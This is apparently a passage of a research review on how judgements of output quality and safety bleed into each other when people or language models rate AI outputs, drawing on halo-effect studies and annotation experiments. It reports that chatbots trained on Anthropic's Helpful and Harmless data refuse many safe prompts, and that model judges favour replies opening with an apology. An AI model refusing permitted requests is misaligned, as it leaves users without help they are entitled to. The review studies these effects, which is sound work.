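Suppose that raters see two versions of the same picture, one point apart in quality, and give the worse version a harm score 0.3 points higher. The sum *γ* + *β* is then −0.3. The defects could be upsetting people, so that *γ* is −0.3 and *β* is zero, or they could be harmless and the raters have mixed up the two judgements, so that *γ* is zero and *β* is −0.3. The ratings would be identical in both cases, so hiring more raters would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not help separate *γ* from *β*.

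The two effects can also cancel out. If a neater forgery is 0.3 points more dangerous but its professional look leads raters to score it 0.3 points safer, the safety ratings won't change with quality. An analyst might conclude that the raters had separated the two judgements perfectly, even though they had missed a real increase in harm.

Even the sum is uncertain unless the content is held constant. In ordinary outputs, *h* and *q* may be related, for instance because a better generator is also more likely to produce violent scenes. The link between quality and safety ratings would then partly reflect that difference in content.

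Psychologists faced this problem long before generative AI. Eckes and Jin (2022), writing about assessments of human performance, distinguish "true" halo, where two criteria are related in reality, from "illusory" halo, which comes from the rater. *Nature and consequences of halo error* (1993), a review in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, found the two so hard to tell apart that it proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research.

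The model treats quality as a single number, although scan noise can make a forgery both technically worse and more believable. It also assumes that quality has the same effect whatever the content. The rule in *FVH-Bench* about polished but harmless images implies otherwise, since better workmanship doesn't make harmless content dangerous. It is safer to read *γ* as an average for one kind of output and one kind of quality.

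The value of *γ* also depends on how harm is defined. If harm includes any incorrect information, as in Li and colleagues' scheme, giving the wrong year for a battle counts towards *γ*. If harm means only the risk that a reply could help someone injure others, the error is harmless, and a rater who marks it as unsafe is adding carry-over.

Dividing the sum requires evidence from outside the safety ratings, such as whether people believe a false record or what happens to patients who follow the advice. The video experiments by Wegmann and colleagues are a partial example. The researchers asked viewers whether they believed the video rather than whether it was safe. The answers suggest a positive *γ* for deceptive videos, with no risk of carry-over into a safety label because viewers didn't give one.

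## How a general impression spreads from one rating to another

The halo effect is the influence of a general impression on separate scores. In most experiments on it, people rate other people or several aspects of a text's quality. These experiments show how one judgement can influence another, but they are only indirect evidence about safety labels.

### Thorndike's aviation cadets

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in a 1920 paper, *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from the 1920s, reports his figures for 137 aviation cadets whom one judge had scored on an army rating scale. The scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. The correlation with physique was almost as high as the one with leadership, although intelligence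 could plausibly make a cadet a better leader and has a much less obvious link to physique. Eight judges also rated the same men on their general ability as officers and on flying, a highly specialised skill, and the average correlation between the two was 0.67.

Thorndike's explanation, quoted in *Quoted Definition*, was that raters tended "to think of the person in general as rather good or rather inferior" and let this feeling colour their judgement of each quality. According to the manual, the average rater will not overcome the bias "unless the scale itself aids him to do so". On this view, the remedy lies in the label schema, which Wang and colleagues deny.

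The correlations alone can't show that the judges were wrong, since the cleverer cadets may really have been fitter. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) add in *The Halo Effect* that raters' tastes can produce a correlation even when neither judgement influences the other. In their example, a football player likes hearty men and thinks brawny men are good-looking, while a drama student likes witty men and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, both raters will seem to show a halo. Similarly, one rater of AI images may value realism and worry about gore, while another values tidy composition and worries about stereotypes. If the realistic pictures in a set are less gory and the tidy ones less stereotyped, both raters' quality scores will correlate with their safety scores.

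### One lecturer with two manners

To rule out such explanations, Nisbett and Wilson kept the person constant and changed only the impression he made. They showed 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute video interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a noticeable accent. Half the students saw him act warmly, saying that he enjoyed class discussion and that his exams included questions that made students think. The others saw him act coldly, saying that he allowed little discussion and set weekly multiple-choice quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

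Students who saw the warm version liked him more, rating him 5.48 on average on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 for the cold version. Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. All three differences were far too large to be due to chance.

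The lecturer might have smiled more when he was being friendly, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the two recordings without sound to 34 other students. This group rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both, which suggests that what he said caused the original difference. However, the silent recordings could not rule out a change in his accent, which he might have softened for the friendly role.

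The wording of the questionnaire allows another explanation. Students had to rate how appealing or irritating they would find each characteristic if they took a course from this teacher, on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating". Someone imagining a whole term with an unpleasant teacher could truthfully say that his accent would irritate them more. DIVE's raters were in a similar position, because they had to report their own reactions to images.

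Nisbett and Wilson also asked 34 of the students whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these had made them like him less, which is the reverse of what the experiment suggests. When the researchers pressed the students afterwards, most still denied that their liking had affected the other ratings. Some did so heatedly, and one insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance."

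This makes it hard to measure carry-over by asking raters about it. Wang and colleagues suggest asking how much a distortion affected the perceived harm of an image, but Nisbett and Wilson's students gave unreliable answers to a similar question. The comments in DIVE may also miss cases where a distortion changed a score without the rater noticing. However, Nisbett and Wilson did not ask their students to keep the ratings separate, so the experiment does not show that the students were unable to do so.

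Raters of AI outputs judge a product rather than a person. Nisbett and Wilson describe a closer parallel to this situation, a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed its writer was an attractive woman than when they believed she was unattractive, even though they could judge the text directly. The effect was strongest for a poor essay.

Nisbett and Wilson separate this strong form of the halo effect from a weaker one, in which raters use a general impression to fill in something they don't know. The weaker form is often reasonable. If a chatbot's answer is full of spelling mistakes, a rater who cannot check its medical claims has some reason to trust them less. In the strong form, the impression changes a judgement that the rater had enough information to make independently. Giving raters more information or more time to check should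 therefore help with the weaker form but may do little about the strong one.

### When the halo is real

The distinction between true and illusory halo grew out of the problem with Thorndike's correlations. Psychologists were already debating whether some halo is legitimate by 1939, when Bingham's *Halo, Invalid and Valid* appeared in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. For example, people who make few grammatical errors in written English usually have larger vocabularies, so an accurate examiner tends to give them high marks for both. That correlation is true halo, and any correlation the examiner adds to it is illusory halo.

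For AI outputs, illusory halo corresponds to carry-over, the *β* of the earlier model. True halo includes real dependence (*γ*) and also cases where safety and quality go together for some other reason. For example, an update that upgrades both an image generator's drawing and its safety filters will improve the quality and safety of its pictures, even though neither property affects the other.

Nisbett and Wilson could identify illusory halo because the lecturer's face was the same in both recordings. Without such a comparison, researchers have to estimate how strongly the qualities are actually related, and they have not agreed on a method. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on rating errors from three psychology journals and found inconsistent definitions, measures and methods.

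### Chatbot answers to the wrong question

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the closest controlled test on language model output. Its first experiment used 900 texts, most from four language models and the rest from the human-written reference answers in the datasets. The tasks were to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. Crowdworkers saw two texts at a time and marked each for ten possible errors, including factual mistakes, self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance and harmful content. A separate group gave each text an overall quality score from 1 to 5.

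The researchers sometimes replaced one of the two texts with the same model's answer to a different request, so a rater might see a request to summarise one article next to a summary of another. Such a "distractor" deserves a low quality score because it is irrelevant, but the swap doesn't make its facts less accurate or make it contradict itself more often. Raters scored the distractor below the other text more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. However, they also rated distractors worse on factual errors and self-contradiction.

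The raters had clear instructions to judge each criterion separately where possible, and to pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality and contradiction. They still got this wrong, which suggests that a sentence of instruction is not enough. Hosking and colleagues expect that more precise instructions, several worked examples and trained raters would reduce the effect but not remove it, though they did not test this.

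The halo effect did not appear on every criterion. Raters marked distractors no more harshly for repetition, refusal or formatting. These are relatively easy to check by looking at the text, whereas the instructions asked raters to check facts by searching Wikipedia or Google. In the same experiment, agreement between raters (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect) was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Raters probably relied more on their general impression when checking took more work, which would be the weak form of the halo effect. Self-contradiction fits this account less well, because raters can detect it from the text alone. Some raters may have marked a text as self-contradictory because it contradicted the request, although the form had a separate question for that.

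If the same pattern holds for safety, quality should influence the safety label more when the harm is hard to verify, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer, and less when it is obvious, such as a severed limb in a picture. The experiment can't test this because harmful texts made up less than 1% of the sample, or about three of the 900 based on the published rates. It shows carry-over between different aspects of quality but provides no direct evidence of carry-over from quality into safety.

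### What a checklist does to the overall score

Marking specific errors can also affect the overall score a rater gives. In the same experiment, crowdworkers scored each text's overall quality after marking its errors. Hosking and colleagues compared these scores with those from the group that had never seen the list of errors. For almost every type of error, the error marks correlated more strongly with the overall scores from the crowdworkers who had made the marks. The researchers interpret this as priming, meaning that the list made raters give more weight to the errors it named.

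Some of the difference would probably have appeared without any priming. A rater who wrongly believes that a text contains a false claim will both tick the box for factual error and give a lower overall score. People in the other group don't share the mistake, so their scores will follow the error marks less closely. A better test would compare two groups' scores against a third group's error marks. The checklist also made little difference to the average scores, which differed between the groups by at most 0.13 points for any source of text.

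If priming does occur, question order matters when one form asks about both safety and quality. Raters who have just searched a reply for dangerous content may still be thinking about danger when they score its overall quality. Their safety and quality scores would then be more closely related than their unprompted opinions are.

### Confident writing and missed errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a text's tone affected raters' ability to find errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language, and also collected answers without these instructions, for a total of 1,500 texts. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was.

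Changing the tone might change the true number of errors, so the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The figures below are percentages of texts with an error, excluding refusals.

| How the model wrote | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated the request: crowdworkers | Misstated the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
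| Cautiously | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertively | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Crowdworkers missed many errors in every style, but they missed the most in assertive writing. By the researchers' count, the assertive texts were the least accurate of the three styles and the cautious texts were the most accurate. The crowdworkers' marks suggest the opposite order, so a developer who relied on them could have chosen the least accurate style.

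The researchers' figures are an imperfect standard. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased, and with 300 examples across five styles, each style has only about 60. With so few examples, the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be explained that way.

The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, which would explain their lower error rate. Raters' marks for self-contradiction, irrelevance and formatting did not change significantly with assertiveness. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors raters reported, but it did make them miss repetition.

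This is a halo effect in the strict sense only if an assertive tone improved raters' general impression of a text, which then made them less suspicious. This is possible, since texts rated as more assertive also received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). But a confident tone could also affect judgements of truth without changing anyone's overall opinion of the text. In either case, tone changed a label that was supposed to measure something else.

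The result bears indirectly on safety, because a rater who trusts a wrong dose that is stated confidently will miss the danger as well as the factual error. Hosking and colleagues did not test this. They dropped the question about harm from their second experiment because harmful texts had been so rare in the first.

### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to rate safety because people are slow and expensive. Unlike a student, a model has no feelings about a lecturer's accent, but it has learnt from text in which some features regularly occur together. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether such features affect the safety judgements of 11 models. It used 576 prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, with replies from various chatbots.

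In one test, each model compared a reply with a copy that began with an apology, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The rest of the reply was unchanged, including any harmful content, so a model that judged only the content would call it a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of up to 98% for the copy with the apology, where 100% would mean choosing that copy every time. GPT-4o had a net preference of 83%. Command R Plus showed little preference either way, and the smaller Command R had a net preference of 49% for the reply without an apology.

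The 98% measures how consistently the model preferred an apology, not how heavily the apology weighed against other considerations. Even a slight preference can decide every comparison between otherwise identical replies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore also compared replies from different chatbots, added the apology to all of one chatbot's replies, and measured how much more often that chatbot won. The largest increase was 15 percentage points, for GPT-4 Turbo, which would still be enough to reverse the ranking of two chatbots with similar safety records. The order of the replies could matter even more, with a shift of up to 29 points.

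An apology is more a common feature of safe replies than a sign of quality, so these results mainly show that models treat superficial signs of safety as safety itself. Two of the other features are closer to what people usually mean by quality. Lengthening a reply without changing its meaning shifted the win rate by less than 2.5 points. Adding a made-up authoritative source never significantly raised a chatbot's win rate and lowered it by up to 8 points.

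Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat the added source as irrelevant to safety and leave open why models judged replies with it less favourably. Those judgements may have been partly right. A false claim that chemtrails are real is more persuasive when it cites academic research, so the fake source may have made the reply more harmful.

The researchers also tested a feature they called "halo", a friendly offer of further help at the end of a reply. It changed the win rate by at most 2 points. This is weak evidence about the halo effect in general, because a polite closing sentence may not change how a model judges a reply overall.

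All 11 models are several generations old by late 2026, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current ones, but the researchers' point about validation doesn't depend on the model. If most safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a model that merely detects apologies will agree closely with human raters. In their results, the models that agreed best with people were not necessarily the hardest to mislead. Combining several models' verdicts helped but did not solve the problem.

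Telling a model to ignore such features may not be enough. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models definitions of safety that differed from the usual ones, and found that the models mostly kept to the boundary they had learnt in training. Most of the tests concerned users' requests and none concerned the quality of replies, but the finding is still a reason to check whether a model follows an instruction to judge two criteria separately.

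### Halo in automated essay marking

Research on essay marking comes closer to measuring the halo effect, although all the criteria are aspects of quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models use five criteria to score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Most of the models also scored 1,400 English essays that trained people had already marked. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and methods, including a test of whether the models showed a stronger halo effect than the trained people.

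To separate halo from true differences between essays, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the strength of the essay, the strictness of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. A residual is the difference between the actual score and the prediction. If a rater tends to give unexpectedly high marks for argument to the same essays that get unexpectedly high marks for grammar, the residuals for those two criteria are correlated. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a rater's residuals on different criteria, where zero means no halo.

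In the registered comparison, the language models averaged 0.264 and the trained people 0.148. But the first figure came from Portuguese essays and the second from English ones with different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the models score two sets of the English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed:

| Essays | Two trained people | Language models: range | Language models: median |
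|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 |
| English set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 |

On either set, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two people. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not in the registered plan and came after the first result was known. The measure is also unstable. The same human marks gave values between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the models' scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 with those scores included. Comparing halo figures from different studies is therefore risky.

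The models showed some halo effect, and in a further test, scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved it. There is no good evidence that models are more prone to it than trained people, at least when scoring essays.

In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) studied essays by learners of English and showed that a language model can achieve high correlations with human scores for individual skills just by estimating the learner's overall level. Agreement with human markers therefore does not show that a model judges each skill separately. They propose testing instead whether the model can identify each learner's relative strengths and weaknesses. On this test, the three models they studied were better than a single human rater at finding relative weaknesses and worse at finding relative strengths. A similar test for safety raters would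 use outputs on which safety and quality conflict, such as a well-written reply that gives dangerous advice, or a clumsy but harmless one.

### When caution lowers the quality score

Safety judgements could also influence quality judgements, if a refusal or warning makes raters think less of the rest of a reply. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, a refusal lowered the overall quality score more than any other type of error, and far more than a factual mistake. Different people scored quality and marked refusals, so a single rater's general impression cannot explain the link.

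This is still not evidence of carry-over. The raters were supposed to mark a refusal as an error only if the request was reasonable, and a chatbot that won't summarise an ordinary news article has failed at its task, so a low quality score is correct. On Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scale, a bare refusal likewise gets the lowest score. A refusal of a dangerous request is harder to classify, because a rater may consider it unhelpful or the best possible reply, depending on how the form defines quality.

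A further hint comes from the second experiment, where the instruction to write cautiously raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and the cautious texts received the lowest quality scores. Raters also found more irrelevance and formatting errors in these texts. Hosking and colleagues attribute this partly to the refusals, since a refusal does not look like an answer or follow the requested format. The scores combine the effects of refusing and sounding unsure, so they do not isolate raters' reaction to caution in an otherwise complete answer.

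In one published example, a user asked the chatbot Llama 2 how to make sloe gin. The chatbot replied that making the gin at home might be illegal and that some recipes contained toxic ingredients, and gave no recipe. When instructed to be assertive, it began to give one, and added that it is always best to consult a medical professional before drinking alcohol. A rater could fairly mark the second reply down for needless advice. But if the warning also led the rater to judge the recipe less accurate, their opinion of the warning would have carried over into the accuracy rating.

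Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's method could test for this with little change. Researchers would take a good answer, add a safety warning to a copy, and ask different raters to score the accuracy of each version. The warning doesn't alter the facts in the answer, so any difference in accuracy scores would come from the raters. Testing both necessary and unnecessary warnings would also show whether raters react to any caution or only to caution that seems out of place.

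## What happens when safety and quality are asked about separately

If one answer on a rating form can influence another, an obvious precaution is to separate the questions. When both questions are on one screen, raters can see and compare their answers. Researchers can instead set the questions as two tasks, which puts some distance between the answers, though a rater may remember the first while giving the second. They can also give each question to a different group, so that nobody answers both. In every arrangement, the people judging safety still see how well the output is made.

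The controlled experiments on these arrangements used other pairs of criteria, such as hate speech and offensive language, or a text's fluency and its overall quality. Researchers who separated safety from helpfulness mostly wanted training data and were not testing their raters.

### One screen, two screens or two passes

In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), raters answered everything in one sitting. They scored AI-generated pictures for how well they matched the prompt, for fidelity (roughly, freedom from defects such as distorted limbs) and for harmlessness. They then ranked the four to nine pictures for each prompt from best to worst, with written guidance on what to do when the criteria conflicted. Only the rankings went into the loss function used to train the reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer, so the separate scores served mainly to prepare raters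 for one overall judgement. If marking errors primes raters, as Hosking and colleagues suspect, scoring harmlessness first could also give it more weight in the ranking.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the arrangement of questions changes the answers. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the form. All five used the same definitions and 3,000 tweets, with three ratings per tweet. The figures below are percentages of ratings.

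| Arrangement | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

Raters who saw both questions on one screen used both labels least often. Kern and colleagues suspect that this arrangement is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Part of the difference in label use could come from the tick-box format, however. On the single screen, raters ticked whichever labels applied, so some may have ticked one box and moved on, whereas raters using separate screens had to consider each label individually.

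When raters went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they used each label more often if it came first. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters may have grown tired and done worse work in the second pass. If so, separating the tasks makes the second set of labels worse even if neither judgement influences the other. When the two questions alternated from tweet to tweet, order mattered much less. Hate speech labels were 1.4 percentage points more common when that question came first, a small but statistically significant difference, and offensive language labels hardly changed.

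*Improving labeling through social science insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reported an earlier experiment that found a larger effect of order. In the figures Kern and colleagues cite, raters who answered both questions on one screen marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. On separate screens, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4% with hate speech first, and 39.3% and 33.8% with offensive language first. The hate speech rate fell by more than seven points when that question came second, but the offensive language rate did not rise when that question came first.

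These differences had some effect on models trained with the labels. Kern and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on each set of ratings and tested them on ratings from all five forms. For offensive language, the one-screen labels produced the least accurate model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.772 compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on offensive and inoffensive tweets, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

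The experiments show that a label can depend on the other questions on the form and the order of the questions. They don't show whether raters confused hate speech with offensive language, because a change in how often raters use the two labels doesn't show whether one judgement influenced the other. Both criteria also concern harm, so the questions and their order may affect judgements of quality differently.

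### The same tweets, rated by language models

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They asked for the two labels in separate requests or in one joint request, with either label first. They also varied whether the model received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Every model labelled all 3,000 tweets three times under each of the 12 resulting designs.

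The models were consistent when the design stayed the same. Median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design and 0.76 between different designs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

People and models also reacted in opposite ways to being asked about both criteria together. Joint questions lowered the share of offensive language labels from people by about 6 percentage points. For the language models, they raised it on average by 2.7 points when offensive language came first and by 1.1 points when hate speech came first. The seven models varied a good deal, though, and the average effect was no longer statistically significant once Reiter and colleagues accounted for this variation. A developer therefore can't assume that a form tested on people will work the same way for a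 model, or that one model will behave like another.

Making a separate request to a language model separates the judgements more strictly than showing a rater a second screen, because the model doesn't remember its first answer unless someone supplies it. In Sunkavalli's essay-marking study, separate requests roughly halved the halo effect. But more independent labels are not necessarily more accurate, and Reiter and colleagues had no correct answers to check them against. They used the human labels as a reference without assuming they were correct.

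### Separate tasks for fluency, content and quality

The clearest experiment on separate tasks is *RankME* (2018), a study of systems that turn a structured list of facts into a sentence. For example, the list might give a restaurant's name, food and price range. The researchers took 100 sentences from each of three systems and had three crowdworkers rate each sentence on three criteria:

- informativeness, meaning whether it gave all the useful information in the list
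- naturalness, meaning whether a native speaker could have produced it
- overall quality, including grammar, fluency and adequacy

Workers rated all three criteria either in a single task or in separate tasks. The researchers tested both arrangements with a six-point Likert scale and with magnitude estimation, in which raters score a sentence relative to a reference sentence, for example giving it twice the reference's score if it seems twice as good. They also tested their own method, RankME, in which raters use magnitude estimation to rank several sentences against each other. The table shows how strongly the scores on each pair of criteria correlated.

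| Pair of criteria | Likert, together | Likert, separately | RankME, together | RankME, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The joint Likert ratings seem to show a halo effect. Raters barely agreed with each other about quality (0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) or naturalness (0.07), so neither score reflected much that different raters could detect in the sentence. Yet the two scores correlated at 0.54. Much of that correlation must have come from the raters themselves, either because a general impression influenced both answers or because some raters were more generous on every question.

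With separate tasks, the link between naturalness and quality disappeared, and agreement on quality rose from 0.02 to 0.41 on the Likert scale and from 0.10 to 0.68 with RankME. But agreement on informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78 on the Likert scale.

The researchers conclude that asking about criteria separately can minimise the correlations between them, but of the three pairs, this describes only naturalness and quality well. Naturalness and informativeness were barely correlated to begin with, and the correlation between informativeness and quality became stronger. Separate tasks seem to have changed what raters meant by quality. On the Likert scale, their quality scores followed the sentence's naturalness when they rated everything together, and its informativeness when they rated quality alone.

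A correlation of zero between naturalness and quality may also be wrong. The definition of quality included fluency, so a careful rater should have given fluent sentences somewhat higher quality scores, unless nearly all the sentences were equally fluent. Raters who judged quality separately may have paid too little attention to fluency.

In the separate task on naturalness, raters also did not see the list of facts, because they did not need it. The fall in the correlation could therefore be due to the separate task, the missing list or both. The researchers suspect that the list matters, since they attribute the strong link between informativeness and quality to raters seeing the list in both tasks. Testing separate tasks with the list always visible would have shown how much each change contributed. The researchers also do not report whether different people did the separate tasks. If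 different people did them, the correlation may have fallen partly because one generous rater could no longer raise both scores.

Hiding the list makes the result harder to interpret, but withholding information from raters may work better than asking them to ignore it. A rater who doesn't know that a sentence has left out the price can't mark its naturalness down for the omission.

### What a second group of raters can change

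Quality is difficult to hide from someone judging safety, because a person can't check a picture for violence without also seeing its distortions. DIVE's raters had no quality score to fill in, yet some still reacted to deformed faces as harmful. If Rastogi and colleagues had recruited a second group to score quality, the first group would still have seen the same faces. Adding a second group therefore doesn't change the carry-over, *β*, in the earlier model.

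When one group judges safety and another judges quality, a single rater's mood, generosity or mistakes can't affect both scores. Such shared effects may explain part of the link that Hosking and colleagues found between error marks and overall quality scores from the same people. Using separate groups therefore gives analysts a cleaner correlation between the two scores, even if it doesn't give them cleaner safety labels.

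For text, researchers could in principle rewrite every reply in the same plain style before showing it to the safety raters, so that polish couldn't make a dangerous reply look safe. But rewriting can also remove what makes a reply harmful. If a scam message is dangerous because it is convincing, safety raters who see only the plain version might underestimate the harm of the original.

### Helpful and harmless conversations

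The best-known early attempt to separate the two judgements is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data from 2022. As Chehbouni and colleagues describe it, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for advice or help in one part of the project and tried to provoke harmful replies in the other. They considered quality, completeness and factual accuracy when choosing the more helpful reply, but only harmfulness when choosing the more harmful one. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm.

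The design separates the conversations as well as the questions. The helpful part makes up about 73% of the data and includes a lot about cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless part contains slurs, crime and digital piracy. Since raters judged each pair of replies for either helpfulness or harm, an analyst can't check how the two judgements relate for the same reply.

Models trained on both parts of the data can still refuse safe requests. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the data and tested them with safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. GPT-2 refused 0.1% of these prompts when trained on the helpful part alone and 33.7% when trained on both parts. The researchers counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and they suspect that the model learned these phrases partly from the many chosen replies in which a chatbot had merely failed to understand.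 The model trained on both parts also refused safe prompts more often when they mentioned certain groups, such as African Americans. Asking separate questions prevented neither problem, because both came from the conversations raters were given to judge.

### BeaverTails and its false start

In *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected both safety and quality judgements on the same replies. More than 70 crowdworkers rated replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to questions mostly designed to provoke harmful answers.

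At first, the crowdworkers judged whether each question-answer pair was safe and ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness in a single stage. During the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch they inspected, and they could not use a large part of the rankings. Crowdworkers and researchers disagreed most about how to treat sensitive topics such as gun control, and about how far an answer's correctness, which is a matter of quality, should count towards its harmlessness.

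The researchers then divided the work into two stages:

1. Crowdworkers check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
2. Crowdworkers see a question with several answers, each already marked as safe or unsafe, and rank the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They can flag a safety label that they think is wrong.

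Ji and colleagues report that agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15% after the change, and from 60–70% to around 90% over two months. They believe the yes-or-no questions helped crowdworkers understand what the researchers wanted. This is plausible, but the crowdworkers also gained experience, and the researchers discussed their questions with the annotation company almost daily. No group kept using the single-stage form for comparison. The checks also measured agreement with the researchers, so a rise means that crowdworkers had learned the researchers' standard, which output quality may have influenced.

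In the larger version of the finished dataset, which has 333,963 safety labels, crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe. They agreed 62.39% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 60.91% on which was more harmless. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so agreement on the rankings was much closer to chance than agreement on the safety labels.

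The low figure for harmlessness is surprising because the form fixed some of the comparisons in advance. Crowdworkers had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, and any other order was "a logical error" under the guidelines. If two crowdworkers saw the same safety labels, they had to agree on every pair that contained one safe and one unsafe answer, so their agreement on the remaining pairs must have been lower than 60.91%. Raters apparently judged whether an answer was safe much more consistently than they compared two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

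The rule also lets mistakes pass from the first stage to the second. Suppose a crowdworker marks a harmless answer as unsafe because it reads badly. In the next stage, that answer has to rank below every answer labelled safe, unless someone flags the mistake. The harmlessness ranking is therefore not an independent check on the safety label.

The helpfulness ranking isn't fully independent either, because the crowdworkers could see the safety labels while they made it. The guidelines told them to disregard safety, and even to count a more detailed crime plan as more helpful. But if RankME's finding holds here, it would have been better to hide the labels during this ranking. Nothing would have been lost, since only the harmlessness ranking used them.

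### Quality in the safety instructions

Ji and colleagues settled the argument about correctness in the first stage by counting a false statement as harmful only if it concerns personal safety, the law or morality. One example answer confuses the events of 6 January 2021 with a Ukrainian election, but the guidelines treat it as safe because the mistake is unlikely to harm anyone. Another implies that eating 4,000 milligrams of salt is fine, which the guidelines treat as a dangerous scientific error.

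This is a sensible way to recognise that safety can depend on output quality without treating every error as a danger, but it requires raters to know the facts. Four grams of salt is below the World Health Organization's recommended daily maximum of five, so the guidelines' example of a dangerous error is doubtful.

The instructions for ranking answers by harmlessness again mix safety with quality. Under the guidelines, when two answers are about equally safe, the one with more objective evidence, a more balanced view and less ambiguous wording counts as safer. A bare refusal counts as safe, but an answer with more advice, facts and legal information counts as safer. Some of this concerns harm, since good advice may steer a person away from a crime, but many other rating forms treat evidence, balance and clarity as part of quality. A crowdworker who followed the instructions exactly would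 tend to rank well-written answers as more harmless, just as Li and colleagues' overlapping definitions would lead careful raters to count one error twice.

Ji and colleagues also treat accuracy inconsistently in the helpfulness ranking. In the guidelines, they tell crowdworkers to exclude correctness, but elsewhere in the paper they explain that step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine would count as helpful for being accurate and thorough. It isn't clear whether a detailed but wrong recipe should rank high or low.

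Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and report that its scores were not significantly correlated with the safety labels. This is compatible with raters separating the two judgements well, since marking unsafe answers down as unhelpful would normally produce a correlation. But that same mistake could also explain the result. When a user asks for help with a crime, the most helpful answer is often the most harmful, so perfectly accurate ratings might be correlated too. Raters' reluctance to call a harmful answer helpful could have cancelled out that correlation.

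### Agreement on two preferences and on one

*SAFE RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a companion project by many of the same researchers, compared separate preferences for helpfulness and safety with a single overall preference. Crowdworkers labelled answers from the project's first round of training in both ways. When asked separately, they agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When asked for one overall preference, they agreed 61.65% of the time. Researchers who checked a sample of the work approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the single preferences.

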